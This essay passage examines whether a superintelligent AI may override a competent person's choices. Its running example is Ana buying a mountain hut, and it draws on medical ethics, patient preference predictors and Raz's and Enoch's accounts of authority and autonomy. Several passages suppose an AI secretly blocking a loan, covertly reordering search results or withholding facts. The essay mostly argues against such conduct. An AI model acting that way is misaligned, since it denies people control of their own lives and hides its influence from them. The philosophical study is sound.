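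A superintelligence might offer a reason that the doctor didn't have, a forecast that the patient will be glad afterwards. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because she might be glad to be alive and still think that the surgeon wronged her. She might also be glad only because the transfusion, or the rejection by her congregation that followed, had changed what she believed. In that case the override would have helped produce the gladness that was supposed to justify it.

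The Witness's case also complicates the division of labour between the doctor's facts and the patient's values, because her refusal depends on a belief about what God commands, which is either true or false. A surgeon has no expertise on that, but a superintelligence might claim to have weighed the evidence for every religion and found the evidence for hers too weak. She would still differ from the man in Mill's example who doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. He turns back as soon as he hears about the damage, whereas she has heard the arguments against her religion many times and kept her faith. If comparing her to him justified overriding her, it would also justify overriding most of the people who have ever lived, because their plans depended on religions that contradict one another, and at most one of those can be wholly right.

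*A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism* (Pope, 2002) defends overriding some informed choices, but only when there is strong evidence, a significant harm to prevent, a high probability of success and no morally better alternative. The interference must also do less harm than it prevents and restrict the person as little as possible. Finally, the person must have either little autonomy at stake in the restricted conduct, or a great deal at stake for irrational reasons. Better prediction would help with the evidence and the probability of success, but it would not settle whether the Witness, who plainly has a great deal at stake, is irrational. Ana has less at stake than the Witness but still a lot, and a few years of regret may not amount to significant harm.

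Patients may refuse the same treatment for different reasons. A Jehovah's Witness who wrongly thinks the hospital's blood carries a virus needs a better explanation, while one who refuses only when her family is in the room needs a private conversation with the surgeon. In both cases the doctor can learn the reason by asking, without giving her anything she has refused.

### Informed consent and where it breaks down

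Informed consent is how medicine handles the gap between what doctors and patients know. The doctor tells the patient what is relevant to her choice, including the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, its risks and the alternatives, one of which is doing nothing, and she accepts or refuses. LSU Law says that this requirement has ended paternalism in the narrow sense of replacing the patient's judgment with the doctor's.

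Sometimes patients don't know what they want until they talk it over. In the Emanuels' interpretive model, the doctor acts as a counsellor who helps the patient work out what she values and which treatment fits those values. A superintelligence could be very good at this. It might ask Ana whether she would still want the hut if nobody ever visited, and the question might help her more than the 90% forecast.

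If advisers can explain what they know, their greater knowledge is a reason to explain it rather than to take over. The case for taking over is strongest where explanation fails. In medicine, explanation can fail because there is no time, the matter is too complicated, or the patient does not believe the doctor.

Doctors act first when there is no time to ask. Childress and Siegler (1984), in *Metaphors and Models of Doctor-Patient Relationships*, connect the paternalist model with anaesthesia, acute trauma, coma and delirium, where the patient can't take part in the decision. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger assumes that he would want to live, and asks him as soon as he wakes. Similarly, a superintelligence could reasonably freeze Ana's bank account at 3 a.m. if a thief seemed to be emptying it, then ask her about the payments in the morning. But buying a mountain hut takes months,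 which leaves plenty of time to talk first.

Complexity is less of an obstacle than it seems. A patient can choose between surgery and radiotherapy without knowing how radiation damages a cell, because she needs to know only how each is likely to affect her. Ana could use a forecast that no human being could derive. She could not check it, but she could weigh it as she weighs a surgeon's estimate. Some things are hard to convey even to an intelligent listener, such as what a fifth winter alone feels like. The system could still describe it, or put her in touch with people who have lived through one. Complexity also gives the explainer power, because someone who must choose three facts out of ten thousand can steer the listener by which ones they pick.

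Disbelief is the hardest of the three, because the person has the information and rejects it. An English court faced this in 1994 in Re C. A man with paranoid schizophrenia in a secure hospital had gangrene in his foot, and he refused an amputation even though a surgeon put his chance of surviving without it at no more than 15%. The judge asked whether the man could understand and remember the information, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. He decided that the man could, and forbade the hospital to amputate without his written consent. The man survived with less drastic treatment, though this doesn't prove the surgeon wrong, since the surgeon had given him some chance.

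The judge's test makes belief part of competence, which would be dangerous if a superintelligence applied it. When a delusion prevents someone from believing a doctor, his disbelief may be a sign that he cannot decide for himself. But Ana's doubts about the system could come from ordinary caution about who built it and what it is for. If such doubts counted as incompetence, the system would gain the right to decide for everyone who mistrusted it.

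### An AI that predicts the patient's values

In the cases so far, the doctor has been the expert on treatment and the patient the expert on what she values. A system that could predict both her prognosis and her values would challenge that division. Medical researchers have already looked for such a system, because some patients can't say what they want.

When a patient loses the ability to decide, doctors in much of the world turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate has to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies that tested how well surrogates do this. Researchers described situations such as a coma after a stroke, asked patients which treatments they would want,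 and asked each patient's surrogate to guess the answers. Surrogates the patients had picked did no better than next of kin. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either, and several studies found that doctors guessed even less accurately than relatives.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a simple rule drawn from national surveys. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. The rule uses no information about the individual patient.

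Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a full proposal in 2014, the patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes a large survey that would record people's circumstances, attitudes and treatment preferences, and a statistical model that would use the results to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably choose. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version that would train a language model on the individual patient's emails, medical records, earlier treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. The surrogate could ask the model what the patient would want.

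Nobody has yet published a test of that system on patients, but researchers have run two related tests. Starke and colleagues in Switzerland built the first working predictor. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), they used data on 1,811 people to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and all three of their models predicted this better than the people's own partners did. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Tina Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 some of a patient's choices between cancer treatments and asked it to predict the rest. Their 50 patients were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers.

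| Who or what made the prediction | What it predicted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates in 16 studies | Patients' choices in 151 hypothetical situations | 68% |
| Surrogates, in the situations where the rule could be tested | Whether patients wanted life-saving treatment | 78.4% |
| The simple rule, in the same situations | Whether patients wanted life-saving treatment | 78.5% |
| Swiss models | Whether a person wanted resuscitation | Up to 70.6% |
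| GPT-4, after seeing 28 earlier choices | Synthetic cancer patients' other choices | About 70% |

The surrogates did better in the comparison with the rule than in the review as a whole, probably because the comparison used easier situations. So the rows are not a ranking of the methods.

How accurate the machines seem depends on what they are compared with. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (2025), a conference abstract, puts the accuracy of typical caregivers at 50%, no better than chance. Shalowitz and colleagues' figure is 68%, and *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, gives a median of 71% for surrogates, though individual results ranged from 33% to 100%. A more demanding comparison is with a model that always predicts the more common choice. Ahn and colleagues looked for this comparison when they reviewed six papers that tested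 simulations of individual people. It matters here too, because a rule that used no information about the patient matched the accuracy of people who had known the patient for decades.

Surrogates also tend to err toward prolonging life and away from independence. In the Japanese study, 51.5% of relatives prioritized prolonging life, compared with 37.2% of patients, while 65.1% of relatives and 88.1% of patients prioritized independence. Relatives may be reporting what they want for someone they don't want to lose. A machine would not have that motive, but its training data might contain the same bias.

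### What the critics of prediction say

The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin object that Rid and Wendler's predictor uses the wrong sort of evidence. A woman's age and religion may be statistically linked to refusing a feeding tube, but they are not her reasons. John and Sharadin argue that a correct guess from such evidence does not respect her autonomy. The personalised predictor is partly a reply to them, since it would learn from what she wrote and decided herself.

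They also object that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a preference. Earp and colleagues think this objection holds the machine to a higher standard than people. If a son remembers his mother saying she would never want a ventilator, doctors take his word even if he never understood why she felt that way. The machine could also cite its evidence, such as an email about a friend's stroke, and the family could judge whether it was relevant.

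Jakob Mainz points out that people can have preferences about how others work out their wishes. Someone might accept a wrong guess from her husband but be horrified by a correct one that a program made from her old social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that use of the predictor should be voluntary and that people should choose which records it may read. They cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning how often relatives are wrong. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) describes surrogate decision-makers who thought such a tool was a good idea but wanted to decide how to use it.

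The most serious difficulty is checking the predictions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, accept that no way of doing this is certain, because the patient can't be asked. Even a patient who recovers may not reliably report what she wanted before she fell ill. They recommend comparing predictions with what competent people say about hypothetical situations, as the surrogate studies did. But people don't always choose in a real illness what they said they would choose in an imagined one. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably.

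Earp and colleagues are hopeful because language models have simulated people's survey answers with an accuracy of about 85%, which they say would be much better than most surrogates. But Park and colleagues normalised that figure, and the raw accuracy could be about the same as the surrogates' 68%. The survey questions were also about politics and society, not medical treatment. The personalised predictor might still work, but the present evidence is a poor basis for trusting one with anybody's life.

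### Patients who can speak

Even if the predictor became excellent and hospitals came to rely on it for unconscious patients, they could not then use it to decide for competent ones. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper, divides substituted judgment into two parts, which help to explain why. The first is the question of what the patient would have decided if she had been able to, and the second is the moral claim that doctors should do whatever the answer is. A competent patient can decide, so the question is no longer hypothetical, and her decision is what the system was trying to predict.

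This matters even if we care only about accuracy. If hospitals used a predictor as accurate as the best Swiss model instead of asking 1,000 conscious patients about resuscitation, it would get about 294 of their preferences wrong. For an unconscious patient, the same predictor might be the best option, since the alternative is asking a relative, who may be wrong as often.

A more accurate predictor of patients' choices would disagree with patients less often. A perfect one would predict that the Witness refuses blood and that Ana buys the hut, and neither prediction gives anyone a reason to stop them. To justify an override, the system has to claim that the person ought to choose differently from how she will.

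Earp and colleagues come close to such a claim in their 2026 paper. They say their system should predict the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, not necessarily the choice she would have made. Their example is someone whose morbid fear of needles stopped her from consenting to treatment when she was competent. Once she is unconscious, they argue, doctors should not withhold intravenous drugs merely because of that fear.

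This is reasonable for a patient who can't be consulted, but the same reasoning could justify a great deal of interference if applied to people who can. A system might say that Ana's deeper value is security and that her wish for the hut is a passing mood, like the fear of needles. Unlike the unconscious patient, Ana can reply. A doctor who thinks a conscious patient's fear is defeating her own aims can say so, offer a numbing cream and ask again. She may agree that the fear is getting in her way, or she may explain that needles have nothing to do with it. The doctor can't know whether she will confirm his theory until he asks.

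Medicine judges competence by a minimum standard, not by comparison with the doctor. This counts against a defender of override who answers that everyone is like the unconscious patient in comparison with a superintelligence. A heart surgeon understands a bypass operation far better than any of her patients, but they are competent if they can understand the choice well enough, weigh it and say what they have decided. Mill excluded children both because they fall below a minimum standard and because someone else judges better, and medical practice favours the first reason. By that standard, no improvement in the AI could make Ana lack capacity.

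Buchanan later argued, with Dan Brock in *Deciding for Others* (1989), that the standard for competence should rise with the risk, so that a patient might be competent to accept a safe and effective treatment but not to refuse it. Critics find this odd, since the patient has to understand the same facts either way. A paternalistic superintelligence could use this idea to declare Ana competent to stay in her job but incompetent to leave it. Whoever sets the standard for a decision can settle in advance who gets to make it, so a system that wants to override people should have no part in setting it.

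## Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

Suppose engineers have shown, to everyone's satisfaction, that the system foresees how Ana's move will turn out better than she can and aims only at her good. Mill's bridging claim, that authority belongs with the most competent party, would then give the system the decision about the hut. Medicine counts against that claim, since a surgeon needs his patient's consent however much he knows. But a defender of override can answer that surgeons need consent only because they make mistakes and often misjudge what patients want. The system is supposed to be free of those faults, so the remaining dispute is whether competence gives authority at all.

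### Self-determination and a person's good

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four ways in which a person's right to run their own life might relate to their good. Pope lists them:

1. The two always coincide. Deciding for oneself always has the best results, and the right rests on nothing else.
2. They usually coincide, but when they conflict, the person's good takes priority.
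3. They usually coincide, but when they conflict, self-determination takes priority.
4. They usually coincide, and when they conflict, one has to weigh them against each other.

The first view bases the right to decide on a factual claim, so it fails if a superintelligence can reliably choose better for Ana than she chooses for herself. Turner reads Mill's absolute ban on paternalism as resting on much the same claim.

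The second view can still be held, but its consequences change when the paternalist is a superintelligence. A Victorian legislator who held it could leave people alone because he had no reliable way to tell when someone's choice conflicted with their good. A superintelligence could tell reliably, so under this view it would be permitted to overrule Ana whenever she chose less than the best, even about what to eat for dinner. The third view needs no revision, since its holders never assumed that people choose well.

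On the fourth view, better prediction adds weight to one side, as in the earlier calculation about blocking Ana's loan. If the system is certainly benevolent, a 90% chance of regret makes blocking the loan worth 0.8 to her. If her equally benevolent brother blocked it on a 60% forecast, she would gain 0.2. Either gain has to exceed V, which is whatever she loses by not deciding for herself. Someone who puts V at 0.5 would let only the system block the loan, while someone who puts it at 0.1 would let either do so and someone who puts it at 1 would let neither. The superintelligence therefore changes the verdict only for people who put V between 0.2 and 0.8, and its skill at forecasting regret doesn't help them choose that figure.

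Feinberg defended the third view. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, he held that harm to oneself is never a good reason for the criminal law to forbid substantially voluntary conduct. Two years after *Harm to Self*, he weakened this position, granting that paternalistic reasons always count for something but are rarely weighty enough to override a person's choice. To explain how rarely, he compared the exceptions to a very fat mouse outweighing a very small premature baby, even though human beings weigh more than mice.

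Given this concession, Ana's defenders must grant that her likely regrets count for something, and argue that they count for too little to override her choice. That is plausible if she faces a few bad years in a hut that she can sell. It would be less plausible if the system were nearly certain that a climb she had planned would leave her paralysed.

### A wide gap is not enough

Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, uses paternalism to examine whether the wise may rule the less wise, an arrangement he calls epistocracy. He had earlier named the inference from "you know better" to "you may decide" the expert/boss fallacy, because even if someone is right, others can still ask what makes him the boss. In this paper he starts from what he calls weak anti-paternalism, the claim that saving someone from a mistake is not necessarily enough to justify interfering.

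He then sets a limit to this, the competence gap proviso. Interference is sometimes permissible when two conditions both hold:

- the person falls below some threshold of competence;
- the interference would do enough to prevent serious error.

Estlund warns that the name is too simple, because a gap in competence does not by itself permit one party to interfere with another who is already quite competent. Ana understands the forecast, can weigh it and has made up her mind, so she is above any threshold that courts or hospitals now use. The proviso wouldn't apply to her even if the system were a thousand times better at such decisions.

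Falling below the threshold is not sufficient either. A man with advanced dementia who insists on wearing two hats is not making a serious error. Trying to walk to a town fifty miles away in the snow would be a serious error, but a neighbour as confused as he is would be no help.

A superintelligence also differs from an ordinary paternalistic government in that its power would be one-sided. In a democracy, a helmet law binds the people who voted for it, and each citizen has as much legal power over the others as they have over him. Estlund calls this symmetrical subjection, and he explores the hypothesis that there is a strong presumption against asymmetrical subjection. A superintelligence that could overrule Ana would have a power over her that she did not have over it. Estlund defines subjection by what the other party could do, so she would be subject to the superintelligence even if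 it never used that power. A defender of override must therefore justify both the paternalism and the unequal power.

### Whether the threshold could rise

Estlund offers the threshold as plausible without deriving it from anything deeper, so a critic can ask why it should stay where it is. He raises the same problem about voting. Nearly everyone accepts some competence threshold, since they agree that young children should not vote, but he leaves open why the conventional threshold is right and a much higher one is not. A defender of override could borrow one of Mill's two reasons for excluding children, that someone else judges better, and argue that the threshold rises with the competence of the best available judge.

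Cofnas (2020), in *Coercive paternalism and the intelligence continuum*, rejects a threshold argument that the philosopher Daniel Wikler published in 1979 and Feinberg accepted. Wikler held that each task requires a certain level of intelligence, and that having more than this makes nobody more competent at the task. He concluded that people of normal intelligence, who have enough for the tasks of modern life, are all equally entitled to run their own affairs. Cofnas replies that the ability to reason about one's own interests varies continuously, and that many practical problems resemble IQ test questions. He concludes that coercion may sometimes be appropriate to protect less intelligent people from their errors of reasoning. If he is right, all humans would be near the bottom of a scale that included a superintelligence.

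Sarah Conly, whose defence of coercive laws Cofnas extends, tried to avoid this result by arguing that such laws assume only that everyone is fallible, including legislators. On her account, legislators judge better because they are not facing the temptation. That defence works for a parliament that bans cigarettes but not for a superintelligence, because the case for letting one decide depends on its superiority.

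One reply to the critics is that a better judge does not make a task harder, just as someone who can swim across a lake can still do so after a faster swimmer arrives. Standards do rise with the best available practice when people work on others, which is why a surgeon trained in 1900 would not get a licence today. But nobody would stop that surgeon from rowing across the lake alone just because a motorboat would be safer. For Feinberg, the task people need to be competent at is living their own lives by their own values. Evidence about IQ shows who is better at part of that task, such as working out the cost of a loan, but it does not show that anyone is better than Ana at having her own values.

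This reply is not conclusive, since a superintelligence might also be better than Ana at finding ways to serve her values. But a threshold for competence that rises with the ability of the best judge has a second problem. Ana could become incompetent overnight because a company had released new software, although nothing about her had changed. The system would likewise lose the right to run its own affairs when its successor appeared. Someone might accept these results, but they would have to give up the idea that competence is a fact about the person.

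A better argument for a rising threshold is that the tasks may become harder. *Future Incompetence* (Hanson, 2009) quotes a later chapter by Wikler, who writes that people with mild intellectual disabilities may not seem slow on certain farms but do as soon as they move to a city. If superintelligent systems drafted every mortgage and negotiated every price, Ana might no longer be competent to buy a hut. But others could simplify the mortgage or give her an adviser of her own before taking the decision away from her. A system that had helped make the mortgage incomprehensible would be a poor candidate to decide for her.

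Buchanan and Brock's proposal that riskier choices should require more competence would also raise the threshold. DeMarco argues against such a sliding scale in *Competence and Paternalism* (2002). A superintelligence adds another reason to be wary of the scale, because it would foresee dangers that nobody else had noticed and so class more decisions as risky. People would then count as less competent simply because the superintelligence could foresee more dangers.

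### The comparison with children

A parent who stops a five-year-old from eating a box of vitamin tablets knows better than the child and does nothing wrong. A defender of override says that the system's relationship to Ana is like the parent's to the child.

The child, however, will grow up. McDonough and Taylor (2021) observe in *Disabling Intervention* that most philosophical defences of paternalism in education assume that pupils can develop the rationality and autonomy considered normal for adults. Parents who make a child go to school can say they are helping her become someone who will decide for herself. The system can't say this to Ana, who will be no closer to matching it at 80 than at 50. Its authority over her would also have no end date, unlike a parent's.

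McDonough and Taylor criticise these defences for leaving out students labelled with intellectual disability. Their criticism complicates the contrast with Ana. If it is sometimes right to overrule a person who will never catch up with other adults, then the prospect of growing up can't be the whole justification, and someone who defends overruling Ana could put her in the same group. Ana differs from such a person because she can already understand and weigh her options. The comparison with children therefore needs a fixed threshold for that ability as well, or it would apply to everyone.

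Even with children, knowing best does not automatically give someone the right to decide. Estlund says only that certain people may interfere with a young child. A child psychologist who lives next door might choose a better school for the child than her parents would, but he may not enrol her in it. He could step in if the parents were starving her. So the clearest case of permissible paternalism depends on the paternalist's role as well as superior knowledge, and nobody has given the system a parent's role in Ana's life.

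### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority offers a more promising route from competence to a right to decide, and it doesn't require consent. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that one party normally has authority over another when the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by treating the first's directives as binding than by working out what to do alone. Raz calls this the service conception, because an authority exists to serve the people under it.

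Raz's model of authority is an arbitrator. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect a decision based on the reasons that apply to them, not on the arbitrator's own interests. They then act on the decision, because treating it as one more consideration alongside their original arguments would defeat the point of arbitration.

On this account, authority varies by person and by subject. A government may have authority over most people on drug safety, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than its officials. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could have authority over nearly everyone on nearly every subject.

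Raz's second condition, which he states most clearly in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), is that it must be better to get the decision right than to decide for oneself. The question of whether the hut's roof will bear the snow meets this condition, and Ana would be foolish to trust her own guess over the system's calculation. Her choice of husband probably doesn't, since most people would rather choose for themselves and take the risk than have a better match imposed on them. Leaving a career to run a mountain hut seems closer to choosing a husband than to judging the roof.

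The condition sets no threshold for how bad a decision must be before getting it right matters more than making it oneself. If the hut were sure to kill Ana, even people who value choice highly might think that getting the decision right mattered more. Raz also thought, as Pope notes, that autonomy is valuable only when it is directed at something good, so it gives no reason to protect worthless options. A superintelligence might use this against someone whose plan really was worthless. But looking after walkers in the mountains is a worthwhile way to live, whether or not Ana comes to regret it.

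Raz's two conditions would not justify the secret override even if both were met. The authority he describes works through directives that people can follow, and Ana receives no directive when the bank turns her down and she blames bad luck. Raz also requires that people be able to know who has authority over them. At most, the system would be entitled to tell Ana openly to keep her job, and she would then have a strong reason to comply. This leaves open whether it could force her if she refused.

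Some critics think that Raz gives too much authority to the better judge. Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, points out that someone may save more for retirement by following a financial expert's instructions exactly. That gives the person a good reason to follow them, but it doesn't give the expert standing to demand it. If Darwall is right, the system would have no standing to demand that Ana follow its advice, even though she might be unwise to ignore it.

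### Two things that autonomy can mean

The argument so far has treated self-determination as a single value, but Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, divides it into two. He starts from people's unease about nudges. He notes that it remains even when they assume that no one will abuse the power to nudge, when others do know better what is good for them, and when they admit that they are weak-willed and that the salad is better for them than the chips. Mistaken or malicious paternalists therefore can't fully explain the unease.

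One of the two values is non-alienation, which means a person's life fits their deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means the person has the final word. Enoch imagines that he is committed to a diet for his health and his family but gives in to a dessert. He has acted against what he cares about most, though nobody forced him. If his son, knowing his weakness, takes the dessert away, Enoch's life fits his commitments better. But if Enoch insists on having it, taking it away denies him the final word, which also undermines his autonomy.

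The distinction lets a superintelligence argue, as the paternalists Mill had in mind seldom could, that it is overriding Ana for the sake of her own autonomy. The table is based on the assumption that her deepest commitment is to living near her friends and that the hut is a passing enthusiasm.

| What the system does | Does Ana have the final word? | Does her life fit her deep commitments? |
|---|---|---|
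| Says nothing, and she buys the hut | Yes | No |
| Reminds her of her friends, and she decides to stay | Yes | Yes |
| Puts a short lease above the sale in her search results without saying why, and she never buys | Yes | Yes, but not because she thought it through |
| Secretly blocks the loan | No | Yes |

Only honest advice gives Ana a life that fits her commitments, control over that life, and the right connection between the two. Enoch argues that nudges such as reordering her search results damage this connection, even though she could still have scrolled down and so seems to have kept control. He compares autonomy with knowledge, which, on some theories, requires a person to reach the truth through their own ability and not by luck. In the same way, Ana's life should fit her commitments because she has directed it, not because someone else has arranged the fit.

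If the hut is itself one of her deep commitments, blocking the loan damages both values. Enoch gives a similar example of an employer who wants a worker to stay and makes the worker's other options unavailable. If the worker then stays, that choice is much less autonomous, whatever the employer's motive.

Enoch does not claim that every offense against autonomy is wrong. Autonomy comes in degrees, and he counts it among the things that make a life go well. Someone could accept his distinction and still think the system should move the lease to the top of the list, since that takes away little autonomy, but should not touch the loan.

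### Handing decisions over

None of this shows that people should keep every decision for themselves. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humanity should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, for three reasons. AIs could be more virtuous than people, because their makers can aim at virtue and evolution did not. They could also be far more intelligent, and they could decide fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change.

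Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand over most critical decisions only after they have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and have seen them do well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company. The AIs should also have stable preferences but be willing to revise their values for good reasons. To the objection that handing over these decisions would disenfranchise people, Bentham's Bulldog replies that voters already hand decisions to their representatives, and that few people object to barring children from voting.

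These arguments concern decisions that affect others, such as how to share out resources in space. Estlund points out that a vote is a share of power over other people, so a person's claim to it is much weaker than their claim to run their own life. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. One could therefore accept all of these arguments and still let Ana buy her hut.

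There is a good case for handing over private decisions as well. Ana could let the system manage her pension, compare her insurance policies and decide when she needs a medical check-up. She would get better results and have more time for the things she enjoys. If she finds large decisions exhausting, she might reasonably hand over some of those too. A person who relies on someone wiser still runs her own life if she chose to rely on them and can stop.

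Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, compares a person to a sovereign state to explain why delegating a decision differs from having it overridden. A state may grant home rule to one of its regions, but the region's powers are a privilege that the state can withdraw, whereas the state's own authority is a right that nobody delegated to it. If Ana asks the system to manage her pension, the system is like the region. But if the system lets Ana run her life because it expects her to choose well, and would step in whenever it expected otherwise, then Ana is like the region, however rarely it steps in. The two arrangements might look the same on most days, since the system would leave her alone under both.

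The Irish political philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Estlund quotes, captures the difference in his definition of domination. He holds that one party dominates another in a choice to the extent that it has a power to interfere which the other does not control. If Ana can dismiss a system, she controls its power to interfere.

That control can shrink without anyone formally taking it away. After fifteen years of the system handling her money, Ana might no longer be able to read a bank statement, so she would be afraid to dismiss the system. It might also treat her wish to dismiss it as one of the mistakes it is meant to prevent. She would have a real power to withdraw only if she knew what the system was doing, had some other way to manage, and could make it stop even if it judged her reasons to be poor.

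She might want to give up even that power, as Odysseus did until his ship was past the Sirens. Feinberg says that a state has a sovereign right to give away some of its sovereignty, as the United Kingdom did when it recognised India's independence. By analogy, a person could permanently give up control over part of their life, though Mill would have refused to enforce such an arrangement. Feinberg admits that he can't prove his doctrine of personal sovereignty and can only hope that it matches attitudes his readers already hold, especially about themselves. So he can't show that someone who would happily give a wise machine the final say over their life is making a mistake.

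### When people step in for others

Philosophers' intuitions about thresholds can be compared with what people do when they have power over someone else's choice. *Knowledge and Freedom* reports two experiments by the economist Max Grossmann. Participants could let a "chooser" pick between a certain sum of money and a lottery with a one-in-five chance of paying nothing, or they could impose one of the two options. The participants knew the odds, and their own pay did not depend on the result.

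In the first experiment, 300 students in Cologne decided whether to interfere with choosers who had seen between zero and a thousand trial draws of the lottery, or who knew the exact odds. Participants interfered less often the more the chooser knew. In the second, with 600 students from Cologne and Maastricht, about 22% interfered when the chooser knew nothing about the odds, and about 8% when the chooser knew them. When the chooser was equally likely to be informed or ignorant, 31% interfered, more than when participants were sure the chooser was ignorant. Grossmann has no explanation for this.

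These results show that people are more likely to interfere when the chooser is ignorant, as Mill would have expected, but that most people leave even an ignorant chooser alone. They don't show whether people accept Estlund's threshold, because telling the chooser the odds both closes the knowledge gap between the two parties and makes the chooser competent. The results therefore fit his proviso as well as they fit the simpler rule that the better-informed party should decide. An experiment that separated the two would need choosers who knew enough and interveners who knew far more, as in Ana's case.

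Grossmann also let participants decide whether to tell a chooser the odds, and about four in five did. Among the 290 who could impose an option as well, 24% of those who withheld the odds interfered, compared with 6% of those who disclosed them. He estimates that about 3% of participants kept the chooser ignorant strategically, and he calls the general practice "paternalism by omission". He thinks health officials do this when they leave exaggerated fears of smoking uncorrected because those fears discourage smoking. A system could do the same to Ana by telling her only about the huts that failed.

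Knowing what the chooser wanted did not make interveners neutral. For one chooser, Grossmann told participants which option the person would pick with full information. Those who interfered took this into account, but he could not show that it influenced them more than their own preference did. When chooser and intervener both preferred the certain sum, interveners imposed it 80% of the time, but when both preferred the lottery, they imposed it only 52% of the time, though this comparison rests on 77 people. Interveners seem to have thought the safe option was the proper one to impose on someone else. An AI that learned from human judgments about when to step in might pick up the same habit and favor Ana's job because it is the safe option.

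### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, counts respect for people's right to make decisions within their own purview as part of being helpful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Anthropic also tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to treat any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It accepts users relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection.

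The 2025 editions of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, tell the model to point out briefly and respectfully when a conversation seems to be heading against the user's long-term goals, and to respect the user's decision once they have understood the concern. The rules also forbid the model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by concealing relevant facts. Both companies make exceptions for emergencies such as a risk of suicide, where the person may not be choosing freely.

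Under either company's rules, a chatbot could warn Ana about the 90% forecast and then help her write the business plan, but it could not secretly arrange for the bank to refuse her. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh autonomy against welfare with a lean towards autonomy, much as Feinberg did after his concession, while OpenAI's instruction on long-term goals lets the user decide after a warning, which is also Mill's rule for people who know the danger they face.

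Published rules are not evidence of how models behave. Sharma and colleagues analysed conversations with Claude from the month before Anthropic published this constitution, so their data can't show whether it has changed how Claude behaves.

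## Whether a person's own point of view helps make up their interests

Arguments about thresholds and authority concern whether a superintelligence that knew Ana's good better than she does would be entitled to interfere. A bolder defence of her choice is that it could not know her good better. A geologist can know more than Ana about the rock under the hut, because the rock is the same whatever she thinks of it. But living at the hut may be good for her partly because of what she cares about. If so, her own point of view is part of what the system is trying to learn about, and she seems better placed than anyone to know it.

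### The argument and its gap

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's standpoint, meaning the values, attitudes and concerns from which they judge what matters in their life, partly makes up their good.
2. No outsider occupies that standpoint.
3. So no outsider can know the person's good as well as the person does.

This is stronger than Mill's knowledge premise, which is only that outsiders happen to know less. If the argument worked, it would hold no matter how well machines could predict people, because better prediction would not put a machine in Ana's place.

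The conclusion doesn't follow, because other people can know a fact even when it depends on someone's attitudes. What a will means depends on what its author intended, but a reader can work that out from the wording, her letters and the people she was fond of. The solicitor who took notes when she signed it may know what she meant by "the house" better than she does twenty years later. Which song is Ana's favourite depends entirely on Ana, but a streaming service might identify it while she is still hesitating between three.

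The argument conflates making something true with knowing that it is true. *Against Utilitarianism*, a forum post about the philosopher David Sobel's work on well-being, draws a similar distinction. On one view, people's motivations track independent truths about what they have reason to do, roughly as a thermometer tracks the temperature. On the other view, their responses constitute those truths. Ana's attitudes could play either role and still be known to others.

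A defender could close the gap by adding that having a point of view gives a person knowledge of it that nobody else could get. This is partly true, since no record contains all of Ana's present feelings or unspoken aims. But her advantage is that she has better evidence, which someone else could surpass, and it is weakest when she has to imagine a different life. With this addition, the argument relies on Mill's knowledge premise again and is just as vulnerable to better prediction.

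If a person's standpoint partly makes up their good, a system that knew everything about human lives in general but nothing about Ana's concerns could not know what was good for her. How much this protects her from a system that does know her concerns depends on how strongly her good is connected to her standpoint, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

### Goods that have to engage the person

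The American philosopher Peter Railton held in *Facts and Values* (1986) that what is good for someone must have some connection with what they would find compelling or attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. He thought a conception of someone's good that could leave them entirely cold would be intolerably alienated. Philosophers call this the resonance requirement. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire theories to a similar intuition, that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to that person's own goals.

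Suppose a system calculates that Ana has a rare talent for chess and would gain most from a life devoted to it. She has played and finds it dull, and nothing the system could show her about the game would interest her. Railton's requirement implies that chess would not be good for her, however well she played, though it might still be good for her brother.

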